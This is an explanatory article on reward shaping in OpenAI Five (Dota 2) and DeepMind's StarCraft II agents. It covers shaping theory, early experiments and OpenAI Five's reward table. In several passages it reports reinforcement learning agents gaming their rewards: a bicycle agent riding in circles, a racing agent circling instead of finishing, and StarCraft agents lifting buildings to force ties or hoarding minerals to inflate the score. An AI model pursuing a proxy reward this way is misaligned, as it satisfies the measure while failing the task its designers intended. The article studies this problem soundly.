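# Reward shaping in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: hand-set rewards for Dota 2 and rewards drawn from human replays for StarCraft II

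## Why winning alone is a hard reward to learn from

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are AI systems that learned to play strategy video games. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar, which reached professional level at StarCraft II the same year. Both systems relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them.

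The obvious reward for a game is its result, with a point for a win and a point off for a loss. OpenAI and DeepMind both wanted agents that win, but OpenAI also rewarded events such as collecting gold, and DeepMind sometimes rewarded agents for following a strategy taken from a human game. They added these rewards because the games are long, and reinforcement learning is harder when the reward arrives late.

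### The two games

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a large building inside the enemy base, and towers guard the approaches to it. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk in a constant stream towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") receives gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Players therefore spend much of the early game waiting until a creep is nearly dead and then trying to land the last hit.

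A typical Dota 2 game takes about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on OpenAI Five. The game runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game, whereas chess games usually last about 80 moves and Go games about 150. At each step OpenAI Five chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, and it sees only the parts of the map near its own side's units and buildings. OpenAI simplified the game somewhat by supporting only 17 of the 117 heroes and leaving out a few items that let one player control several units at once.

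In its most common competitive form, StarCraft II is a game between two players. Each player gathers minerals and vespene gas, constructs production buildings, builds an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and because each race has its own units and buildings, a plan for one does not transfer directly to another. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour, according to the paper that opened StarCraft II to reinforcement learning research (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*).

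The central trade-off is between economy and army. Minerals spent on workers bring in more minerals later, but workers defend poorly against an early attack. Players manage this with a build order, the sequence in which they make units and buildings. A build order aimed at an early attack can win outright against an opponent who has spent everything on growth, but it can lose badly to one who has prepared. Fog hides most of the map, so players have to send out scouts to learn which kind of opponent they face.

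### Rewards, policies and values

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. For example, when a creep is nearly dead, a Dota 2 policy might give a 70% probability to attacking it and divide the rest among other actions. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controls each of the five heroes. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less.

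The expected reward comes from the value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given position. For a Dota 2 team that has lost most of its towers and trails in gold, the value is low even though the game is not over. A good value function helps a great deal because a sudden drop in value reveals a mistake long before the final result does. But the agent also has to learn the value function from the same rewards.

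Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The agent maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards after the present moment and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Rewards count appreciably over a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions. With γ = 0.999, for example, the horizon in Dota 2 is 1,000 decisions, or a little over two minutes of play. At the start of a 20,000-step game, the reward for winning is then discounted to about two billionths of its size. With γ = 0.9999 it keeps about 13.5% of its size, but the agent has to sort out the effects of everything that happens over a much longer stretch of the game.

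A reward given only for the final result is called a sparse reward. In Vinyals and colleagues' StarCraft II environment, it is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with zeros at every step before the end. A sparse reward makes it hard to work out which earlier actions, or which teammate's actions, led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. A Dota 2 team makes about 100,000 choices in a game (five heroes times 20,000 steps) and receives one number at the end. If a hero walks into an obvious ambush in the fifth minute and the team wins anyway, walking into the ambush receives the same credit as the winning attack. In StarCraft II, a defeat in the twentieth minute may result from a building the player put up in the second minute. Bad moves do turn up more often in losses than in wins on average, but it can take a very large number of games for the difference to show.

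Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, eases one part of the problem. A beginner who meets only experts loses every game, and a reward that never varies can't show which moves were better. A beginner playing against itself wins about half the time. Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%.

A sparse reward can still work. *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, a survey by Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go from self-play and the final result, without human games. Learning this way is easier in Go, however, because both players see the whole board, the game is short, and the program can search ahead through possible continuations before each move. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the move probabilities that this search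 produced, so it had a target at every move as well as the final result. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played games with hidden information and chose their actions without a comparable search.

### Reading the ratings

Developers track progress with ratings computed from match results. OpenAI used TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players online. With OpenAI's settings, an agent rated 8.3 points above another wins roughly 80% of the time. TrueSkill treats a player's performance in a game as a bell curve around their skill, so doubling the gap raises the win rate to about 95%. These percentages would differ under other TrueSkill settings.

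DeepMind used Elo, the rating scale familiar from chess. In Elo, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points. A gap of 100 gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. That figure can't be used to convert between the two projects' ratings, because they come from different games and pools of opponents.

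A single number also cannot show cycles among strategies. In both games, strategies can beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so a highly rated agent may still lose regularly to a particular low-rated opponent.

### Extra rewards, safe and unsafe

One way to deal with sparse feedback is to use a shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate events to the reward for the final result. In Dota 2, for example, the agent might get a small reward for a last hit and a larger one for destroying a tower. Feedback then arrives within seconds, but the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards without learning to do the task well.

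Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this problem with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. Nearly two decades later, OpenAI described a similar failure in a racing game, where its agent circled instead of finishing the race.

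Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a bicycle on a short line of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point on each round trip. With no discounting, it does better to move back and forth forever than to collect the 100.

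The repair is to charge for steps back as well as paying for steps forward, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what form the charge should take. Give every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential. (A state is a full description of the situation.) Whenever play moves from state s to state s′, add the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

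where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. This is potential-based shaping. In Dota 2, Φ might be a team's lead in gold. Gaining gold would then pay, and losing it again would cost about as much. The theorem is that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

To see why, add up the extra payments over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a last state s_N, discounting each one by the time at which it arrives:

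[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. Matching terms in each later pair of adjacent brackets cancel in the same way, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts. As long as the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total reward of every possible course of play, so their ranking doesn't change.

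For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and ends in state C, and γ is 0.9. It can go straight to C for a reward of 8, or go through B, which gives no reward on the first step and 10 on the second. The detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 more than the direct route. Now set Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(C) = 0. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 to the step from A to B and subtracts 5 from the step from B to C, reducing that step's reward from 10 to 5. The detour is now worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, and the direct route is worth 8 − 2 = 6. Both values have fallen by 2, the potential of the starting state, so the detour is still better by 1.

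| Route | Game reward only | Shaped, Φ(C) = 0 | Shaped, Φ(C) = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 9 | 7 | 23.2 |
| A → C | 8 | 6 | 24 |

If the game also allowed a step back from B to A, the agent would gain nothing by looping between them. The step from A to B still adds 2.5 to the reward, giving the early encouragement that shaping is meant to provide, but the step back subtracts 3.2.

The last column of the table shows what goes wrong when the final potential is not zero. With Φ(C) = 20, the direct route has the higher return because it reaches the 20 one step sooner. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a starker example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the shaped agent chooses the ending with no reward.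 Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, including when the training program cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. If the potential is based on a team's gold lead, the shaping reward has to subtract the winning team's lead when the ancient falls. Otherwise, winning with a larger lead would earn more reward, and an agent might delay winning to collect more gold.

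Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that is not potential-based may make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Many such rewards still do no damage in a particular game, and OpenAI Five's designers did not limit themselves to potential-based rewards.

The theorem also concerns only the best possible policy, and nobody trains a Dota 2 or StarCraft II agent long enough to find that. In practice, a good potential speeds up learning. As Klassen notes, the ideal Φ would be the value function of the best policy, so designers have to use an informed guess about which positions are good. The classical guarantee assumes that this guess stays fixed, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that in current systems the guidance often changes during training,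 and that common engineering steps such as normalising rewards add their own conditions.

### Several players at once

In a game with several learners there is no single best policy, because what works for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria. The proof uses the same telescoping sum, applied to one player at a time while the others' strategies stay fixed. Grześ's condition also applies here, because a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can create an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

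But a game can have many equilibria, and shaping can change which of them the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small coordination game. One agent decides at the start whether the pair takes a safe payoff of 9 or gambles. If they gamble, they get 10 when both pick the same action and −10 when they differ. Without shaping, pairs of learning agents settled on the payoff of 10 in 72% of cases. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, and those pairs settled on the safe 9, never on the −10, which is not an equilibrium. When the researchers instead gave bonuses that were not potential-based, with the largest for mismatching, the agents learned to mismatch and take the loss.

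How much this matters depends on the game. In a duel like StarCraft II, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria are worth the same to a player, so in theory it makes no difference which one training finds. In practice, training stops well short of any equilibrium. Five Dota 2 heroes on one team are more like Devlin and Kudenko's pair. They can settle into a way of cooperating that none of them can improve alone, even if it is worse than another they never tried. Even a shaped reward that met every condition of the theorem could push a team towards a particular style of play.

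### Where human knowledge can enter

Developers can put human knowledge of a game into the reward, into the training data by having the agent imitate human games, or into the agent itself as fixed rules. We should distinguish these because a system can use a lot of human knowledge in one of them and none in another.

OpenAI Five learned from self-play rather than records of human games, but Berner and colleagues write that they built its reward at the start of the project from the team's familiarity with Dota 2. Hand-written scripts also handled some of the play, including the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and the control of the courier, a unit that delivers purchases. By contrast, AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began by imitating 160,000 games by strong human players, and its reinforcement learning then used only the result of the game. AlphaStar also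 began with imitation, but its reinforcement learning still drew on human games, because it was rewarded for matching strategies that DeepMind sampled from replays.

The three routes also differ in how easily training can undo them. An agent that starts from human data can drift away from it if other moves win more often. A shaped reward influences the agent for as long as the developers keep it in place, and the agent has to weigh it against winning. Training cannot change a script, so if the scripted order of purchases is poor, the rest of the policy has to learn to compensate for it.

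## 2017: the first shaped rewards in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

DeepMind and OpenAI published their first results on the two games within days of each other in August 2017. DeepMind, working with StarCraft II's developer, Blizzard Entertainment, released a research environment and some simple agents, none of which could win a game. OpenAI showed a bot that beat professional players at one-against-one Dota 2. Both laboratories had tried rewarding their agents for more than the final result.

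### DeepMind's agents and the Blizzard score

Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents on the sparse reward and others on the Blizzard score, which StarCraft II shows to players after a game. The score adds up a player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and the units and buildings that are alive or under construction. The environment provides the score at every step, so an agent can receive each change in it as a reward.

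For example, mining 50 minerals raises the score by 50. Spending them on a worker leaves the score unchanged, because the 50 points move from resources to units. Losing the worker to an enemy attack lowers the score by 50.

This resembles potential-based shaping with the score as the potential, except that the changes in score replaced the reward for winning instead of being added to it. If we ignore discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. An agent that finishes with a high score therefore earns the same reward whether it wins or ties. Vinyals and colleagues knew the score was only a stand-in for winning, and write that it correlates with winning "to some extent".

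The agents played Terran against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents, which follow hand-written rules. The agents acted about three times a second, and a game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie, so a full-length game took about 5,000 decisions. The researchers tried three network designs and ran each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, enough for about 120,000 full-length games.

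No agent learned to win a game with either reward. With the sparse reward, the most successful agent learned to lift its buildings off the ground, which Terran buildings can do, and move them out of range. The easy opponent then had trouble destroying them within 30 minutes. Surviving to a tie earned more reward than losing, but it brought the agent no closer to winning. Because the agent never beat its opponent, it could learn only from the difference in reward between losses and ties.

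Most agents trained on the score left their first workers mining and built nothing else. This behavior is easy to learn because an untrained agent gives nearly random orders and can quickly raise its score by giving fewer. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) showed an untrained agent failing to keep its workers mining. Hoarding minerals is also safe, because enemies can destroy units and buildings but not unspent minerals.

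The choice of reward doesn't fully explain this failure. Extra workers would have mined more over a long game, so an agent that was good at maximising the score would have built them. Vinyals and colleagues also saw agents do badly in two small practice tasks where the reward matched the goal and came often. In the first, which rewarded agents for collecting minerals and gas, only the best agent with one of the three network designs learned to add workers, and it averaged 3,978 points, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player. In the second, which rewarded agents for building soldiers called marines, the best reinforcement learning agent averaged 6 and the novice 138.

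Imitating people worked better. A network trained to predict players' actions in 800,000 human games built more marines in the full game than the reinforcement learning agents built in the practice task. The researchers suggested starting from imitation and then training on the game's result, and DeepMind later started AlphaStar from human games.

### Simpler actions make the result easier to learn from

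A year later, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reported much more success with an agent that had simpler decisions to make. The agent chose among macro-actions, short sequences of commands that the researchers extracted from expert replays. It picked one per second, so a game of at most 15 minutes took no more than 900 macro-actions. A separate controller decided every eight seconds whether to work on the base or the army. The researchers also used a small map and let the agent build only two types of army unit.

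They compared three rewards: the final result alone, the Blizzard score, and a reward they designed by hand. The hand-designed reward depended on the number of workers, buildings and soldiers during the game, plus a reward for the result and a penalty for taking too long. The final result alone worked about as well as the hand-designed reward against weak built-in opponents, but relatively poorly against level 7, the strongest opponent that does not cheat. The best version of the agent won 93 of 100 games at level 7, after training with the hand-designed reward against easy opponents and then harder ones. That version also used some fixed attack positions supplied by the researchers.

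The Blizzard score was again a poor guide to winning. In tests against level 2, Pang and colleagues found that a higher score did not always mean more wins, because an agent could miss the best moment to attack while raising its score.

These results suggest that the sparse reward was only part of the problem in 2017. Once the agent had fewer and more useful actions to choose from, it won often enough against weak opponents to learn from wins and losses. The extra rewards became more important when the opponent was stronger and wins were rarer. Each comparison covers only one difficulty level, though, so they don't show exactly how strong the opponent must be before the extra rewards become more important.

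In *TStarBots*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) put even more human knowledge into the actions. In StarCraft II, a Zerg player has to build a Roach Warren before producing Roach units. The game has thousands of such dependencies, and the researchers argue that an agent would take a very long time to discover them by trial and error, especially if it only receives a reward at the end. They wrote these rules into 165 macro-actions. Their reinforcement learning agent then beat all ten built-in opponents, including the three that cheat, after one or two days of training on a single GPU.

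### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

In one-against-one Dota 2, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower, according to Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018). OpenAI's bot beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 in this format on 11 August 2017 at The International, Dota 2's biggest annual tournament. The first game took less than ten minutes.

Before OpenAI explained how it had trained the bot, Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, expected a shaped reward based on experience, gold or health. Irpan thought that a reward for winning alone "barely kisses the realm of possibility", but would have found it more impressive because shaping is one of the main ways designers add their own knowledge of a game.

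OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the match, lists rewards for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits. OpenAI (2018) later added kills to the list. Neither post gives the sizes of the rewards.

The bot became very good at last hits. OpenAI had first written a bot by hand, which could get 70 last hits in ten minutes with no opponent. The company estimated that its best trained bot would get about 97 out of a possible 101. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor said the scripted bot had taken about three months to write. The first reinforcement learning bot beat it after a week or two of engineering.

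But the bot also learned to sacrifice something it was rewarded for. Two days before the Dendi match, the team noticed that the latest version was losing a lot of health during the first wave of creeps, and suspected a bug. Their semi-professional tester attacked to punish the mistake and lost five times before finding an answer. In self-play, the bot had learned that taking early damage lured its opponents into fights that it could win. Sidor said that the team had given it no explicit incentive to do this. The rewards for the kills or wins that followed evidently outweighed the reward it lost with its health, although OpenAI did not test whether kills or wins were responsible. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick and stopped using it.

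OpenAI also gave the bot some of its designers' knowledge outside the reward, by supplying a few dozen approved sets of items to buy. When the professional player Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early, the team added that purchase to the list so that the bot would encounter it in training.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI also trained a version of the bot whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and listed the result among its "surprising findings" in June 2018. This version learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly levelled off in the middle of training, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. It still reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional player, compared with 90 for the best bot with a shaped reward.

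If OpenAI used the same TrueSkill settings here as it later did for OpenAI Five, a gap of 20 points means that the shaped bot would beat the win-only bot in about 98% of games. The reward may not explain the whole gap, however. The win-only experiment ran on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while OpenAI lists 60,000 cores for its one-against-one bot. The 90-point bot was also the best result of months of work, which included new input features and improvements to the algorithm. OpenAI reported only one win-only run, and when it compared learning speeds, it did not say how much hardware the shaped runs used.

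The experiment shows that a bot could learn to play one-against-one Dota 2 well without rewards for last hits or kills. DeepMind's StarCraft II agents, by contrast, never won a game. Self-play probably helped the Dota 2 bot a lot, while DeepMind's agents faced an opponent that was already too strong for them. The Dota 2 games were also short, and the bot had no teammates to share the credit with. OpenAI also used far more computing power, and nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes.

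The full five-against-five game is a harder test. Berner and colleagues say the additional rewards were important for training OpenAI Five successfully, although OpenAI later tried a run that rewarded only winning there too.

### Creep blocking with and without a reward

One skill, creep blocking, got its own reward. Creeps cannot walk through a hero, so a player can slow a wave of friendly creeps by repeatedly stepping in front of the first one, as Sportskeeda's *Creep blocking 101* explains. The two sides' creeps then meet closer to the player's tower, where the player can fight and collect last hits more safely.

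Creep blocking is hard to learn from the usual rewards because it happens at the start of the game, before the opponent appears, and its benefits come later. So OpenAI trained a separate model for it, using reinforcement learning with a "creep block" reward. In the match against Dendi, the bot held its creeps back almost to the river that crosses the middle of the map, in what Mineski's *TI7* (2017) called a perfect block.

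Human games seem to have played a part too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said in the Y Combinator interview that he had first trained a model to copy expert players from replays. The model sometimes zigzagged as if blocking when no creeps were nearby, but once it could block reliably, a colleague improved it with reinforcement learning. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of the Dendi match, which states that the bot learned from scratch and did not use imitation learning. OpenAI may have meant only the main model, which took over after the creep block. Brockman did not say outright that the tournament bot used the model that began with replays, but he presented that model as his contribution to the project.

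OpenAI updated the separate model during the week of the tournament and gained one TrueSkill point. If the TrueSkill settings were the same as for OpenAI Five, the new version would win about 54% of games against the previous one.

Later, a member of the team went on holiday and left a two-against-two model training to see how much it would improve with more training. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the model had learned to creep block without any special guidance or reward. So with enough training, an agent could discover the skill without the special reward, because the skill was useful for something else.

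It is less clear what the special reward was useful for. OpenAI said only that the model had no special reward for creep blocking, so it presumably still received the usual rewards for last hits and kills, which creep blocking makes easier to get. The result therefore doesn't show that a bot trained only to win would have learned to block. It also came from a single, unplanned run, and OpenAI did not report whether the model blocked as well as the one trained to do so. Nor did it report how long the model took to learn, so the special reward may still have saved a lot of training time.

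## What OpenAI Five was paid for

Berner and colleagues listed the size of every reward for OpenAI Five and how the training program adjusted each one. They rewarded events that human players generally agree are good, such as gaining resources and killing enemies, and penalised events that players try to avoid. OpenAI did not publish the reward sizes for its one-against-one bot.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
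|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | All five |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five |
| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | All five |
| Destroying a tower (tier 1 / 2 / 3 / 4) | 2.25 / 3 / 4.5 / 2.25 | All five |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | All five |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | All five |
| Losing the courier | −2 | All five |
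| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | One hero |
| Spending gold without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | One hero |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | One hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
| Going from no mana to full mana | 0.75 | One hero |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | One hero |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
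| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | One hero |

A player denies a friendly creep by landing the killing blow on it, so the enemy gets no gold and less experience. Mana is the energy that heroes spend on abilities. Barracks stand behind the towers in each of the map's three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases. Destroying a barracks strengthens the attackers' creeps in that lane, and destroying all of them unlocks mega creeps, which are very hard to hold back. The Aegis is an item that revives its holder once. Teams get it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster.

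A reward given to all five heroes counts five times in the team's total. Destroying a tier 1 tower, the outermost kind, gives each hero 2.25, the same as gaining 375 gold, so the team receives 11.25. Only the hero who gains gold receives the reward for it. Later in training, OpenAI shared these individual rewards across the team too, but sharing divides a reward among the heroes without increasing the total.

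Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because the training program divided them all by a running estimate of their standard deviation. In early 2019, a hero needed 720 experience to go from level 6 to level 7, according to Valve's *Product Update* (2019), the game developer's notes for version 7.21. That experience earned a reward of 1.44, somewhat more than the penalty for dying.

The lane penalty was by far the harshest item on the list. A hero who spent a minute in the wrong lane lost 9 points, more than the reward for winning. OpenAI introduced it because its agents had started to move as a group of five in a single lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other lanes. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that the training program therefore assigned each hero to a random set of lanes and penalised it for leaving them before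 a randomly chosen time in the game. A later experiment suggested that the penalty had made little difference.

### Why kills and last hits have negative weights

OpenAI Five was penalised for killing an enemy hero. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, and Berner and colleagues thought these rewards were very high, so they took some of the total back. For the same reason, they deducted reward for last hits, which they say brings the total for a last hit down to about 0.4. The penalty for kills can look strange without this explanation. *OpenAI Five Dota 2 RL Agent Teardown* (Chauhan, 2018), in which the engineer Robin Chauhan summarised an earlier version of the rewards, has a question mark beside the entry for killing an enemy hero.

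We can check this figure against the game's numbers. In version 7.20, from November 2018, players who denied a melee creep received 20% of its gold bounty, or 7 or 8 gold according to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*. The full bounty for a last hit was therefore 35 to 40 gold. Valve cut the average bounty by 3 gold in version 7.21, which leaves about 35 gold in the version OpenAI Five played against Team OG. A melee creep also gave roughly 60 experience at the time.

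In version 7.20, killing a hero gave 40 experience plus 14% of the victim's own experience, with the total split equally among the killers. Gamepedia gives the gold bounty for the killing blow as 99 + 7.2 × the victim's level, but this formula comes from the notes of a later patch that replaced it, so it is only a rough guide to 2019. The table uses these numbers for a creep and two heroes, each killed by one opponent. It assumes that one hero is level 3 with 600 experience and the other is level 10 with 5,500.

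| Killing blow on | Gold reward | Experience reward | Deduction | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee creep | 35 × 0.006 = 0.21 | 60 × 0.002 = 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Level 3 hero | 121 × 0.006 = 0.72 | 124 × 0.002 = 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.37 |
| Level 10 hero | 171 × 0.006 = 1.03 | 810 × 0.002 = 1.62 | −0.6 | 2.05 |

So killing a hero still earns a positive net reward, and a much larger one when the victim is at a high level. The deduction is the same for every kill, so it removes more than half of the reward for the level 3 hero but less than a quarter for the level 10 hero. These net rewards are low estimates, because a kill could also bring what Valve's *Product Update* (2018) calls the comeback component, which is 70 gold plus 2.6% of the victim's net worth, again divided by the number of killers. If the level 10 hero had a net worth of 5,000, this would add 200 gold and raise the net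 reward to about 3.25.

The reward for a last hit comes to 0.17, less than half of the 0.4 given in the paper. For the reward to reach 0.4, a melee creep would have to give about 175 experience, and at that rate a hero could go from level 6 to level 7 by killing about four creeps. A ranged creep late in the game comes closer to 0.4 because its bounty rises by 6 gold with each upgrade, but by then another adjustment, described below, has reduced the reward.

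*Open AI 5*, a student report by Kollortz at Heidelberg University, reproduces many of the rewards that OpenAI published in June 2018 and gives the last hit a weight of *plus* 0.16. Chauhan also lists last hits among the positive rewards. With a plus sign, the net reward for the melee creep would be 0.49, which is closer to 0.4 but still doesn't match. Either OpenAI changed the weight after June 2018, or one of its two lists has the wrong sign.

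The sign matters more than these totals suggest. Heroes near a dying enemy creep gain experience even if they don't land the last hit, so the last hit itself adds only gold. Landing it on a melee creep is worth just 0.05 more than letting a friendly creep do it if the weight is negative, and 0.37 more if the weight is positive. The gold also buys items that help the hero earn other rewards later.

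### Health and buildings

The reward for health depends on how much the hero has left. If x is the fraction of full health, OpenAI valued it at

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and multiplied the change in this value by 2. The value is 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a hero at full health, but it rises fastest at the bottom. Falling from full health to half costs a hero 0.56, while falling from half to zero costs 1.44, before the separate penalty for dying. Healing works the same way in reverse. A potion that restores a fifth of a hero's health earns 0.62 if the hero starts at 10%, and 0.20 if it starts at 80%.

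Without this curve, the agent would have to learn by dying that it should protect its last few hundred points of health. OpenAI set the formula once and never tuned it. Mana has no such curve, so an ability that uses a fifth of a hero's mana always lowers the reward by 0.15, and the hero regains that reward as the mana returns.

OpenAI split the reward for towers, shrines and barracks into two parts. The team received two-thirds gradually as the building lost health and the remaining third when it was destroyed. For a barracks, this meant 4 for the damage and 2 for the destruction. A tier 1 tower had 1,800 health from version 7.20 onwards, so every hero on the attacking team received 0.15 for each 180 points of damage and another 0.75 when the tower was destroyed.

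The gradual part helps with credit assignment. An untrained team may hit a tower many times before it destroys one, and if the whole reward came when the tower fell, the team would learn nothing from those earlier attacks. The final third gives the team a reason to finish destroying the tower, which makes sense because a nearly destroyed tower still shoots. The reward for the ancient is split in a similar way, with 5 points for its health and 5 for the win that comes from destroying it.

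### Subtracting the other team's rewards

Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, so whatever helps one team win makes the other more likely to lose. But most of the rewards in the table are not zero-sum. If both teams stay on their own side of the map and kill creeps, all ten heroes gain gold and experience. At 500 gold a minute, each hero would earn 3 points a minute without fighting an enemy hero.

Self-play makes such a truce more likely, because both teams use the same or similar networks and learn the same habits. OpenAI prevented it by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. If every hero earns 3 points in a minute, each receives zero. A hero gets a positive reward only when it earns more than the enemy average, so it benefits both from earning more itself and from stopping the enemy from earning.

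Suppose a hero kills the level 10 enemy from the table. Ignoring the victim's lost health, the killer receives 2.05 and the victim −1 before the subtraction, so the killer's team averages 0.41 and the victim's team −0.2. After the subtraction, the killer receives 2.25, each of the killer's teammates 0.2, the victim −1.41 and each of the victim's teammates −0.41, which add up to zero across the ten heroes.

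Each team-wide reward also goes to the opposing players with the opposite sign. Destroying a barracks gives each attacker 6 and each defender −6, and winning the game gives each winner 5 and each loser −5. The list therefore needs no separate penalties for losing a tower or losing the game.

However, the subtraction makes a hero's reward change with events on the far side of the map that the hero may be unable to influence. This makes credit assignment somewhat harder, although the value function can learn to predict part of the change.

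### Rewards that shrink during the game

Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on. A hero who struggles to kill one creep at the start may later kill a whole group with one stroke, so the late game produces much more gold and experience, and therefore more reward. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, training concentrated on the late game and neglected the early game.

They corrected for this by multiplying every reward except the one for winning or losing by

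0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. Each reward loses 40% of its size every ten minutes.

| Game time | Factor | Barracks | Tier 1 tower | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | 6 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.216 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 45 minutes | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 5 |

The reward for destroying a barracks starts out larger than the reward for winning, but it shrinks as the game goes on. It falls below the reward for winning after three and a half minutes, before any team can get near a barracks. In OpenAI Five's two wins against Team OG, the barracks reward had fallen to 0.85 by the end of the longer game, which took about 38 minutes, and to 2.07 by the end of the shorter one, which took about 21. The reward for gold shrinks at the same rate. To match the reward for winning, a hero would need to gain about 830 gold at the start of the game and about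 8,300 gold after 45 minutes.

The factor therefore changes the relative size of the agent's rewards over the course of a game. Early on, the extra rewards are large enough for the agent to learn how to fight and collect gold. By the time either team is likely to win, the reward for winning is larger than the reward for any other single event.

The factor also rewards speed. A team that destroys a tower at 15 minutes earns 1.67 times as much for it as a team that does so at 25 minutes, even before the usual discounting of later rewards. The factor therefore works like a second discount, with a horizon of about 20 minutes, on every reward except the one for the game's result.

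### Where the scheme departs from potential-based shaping

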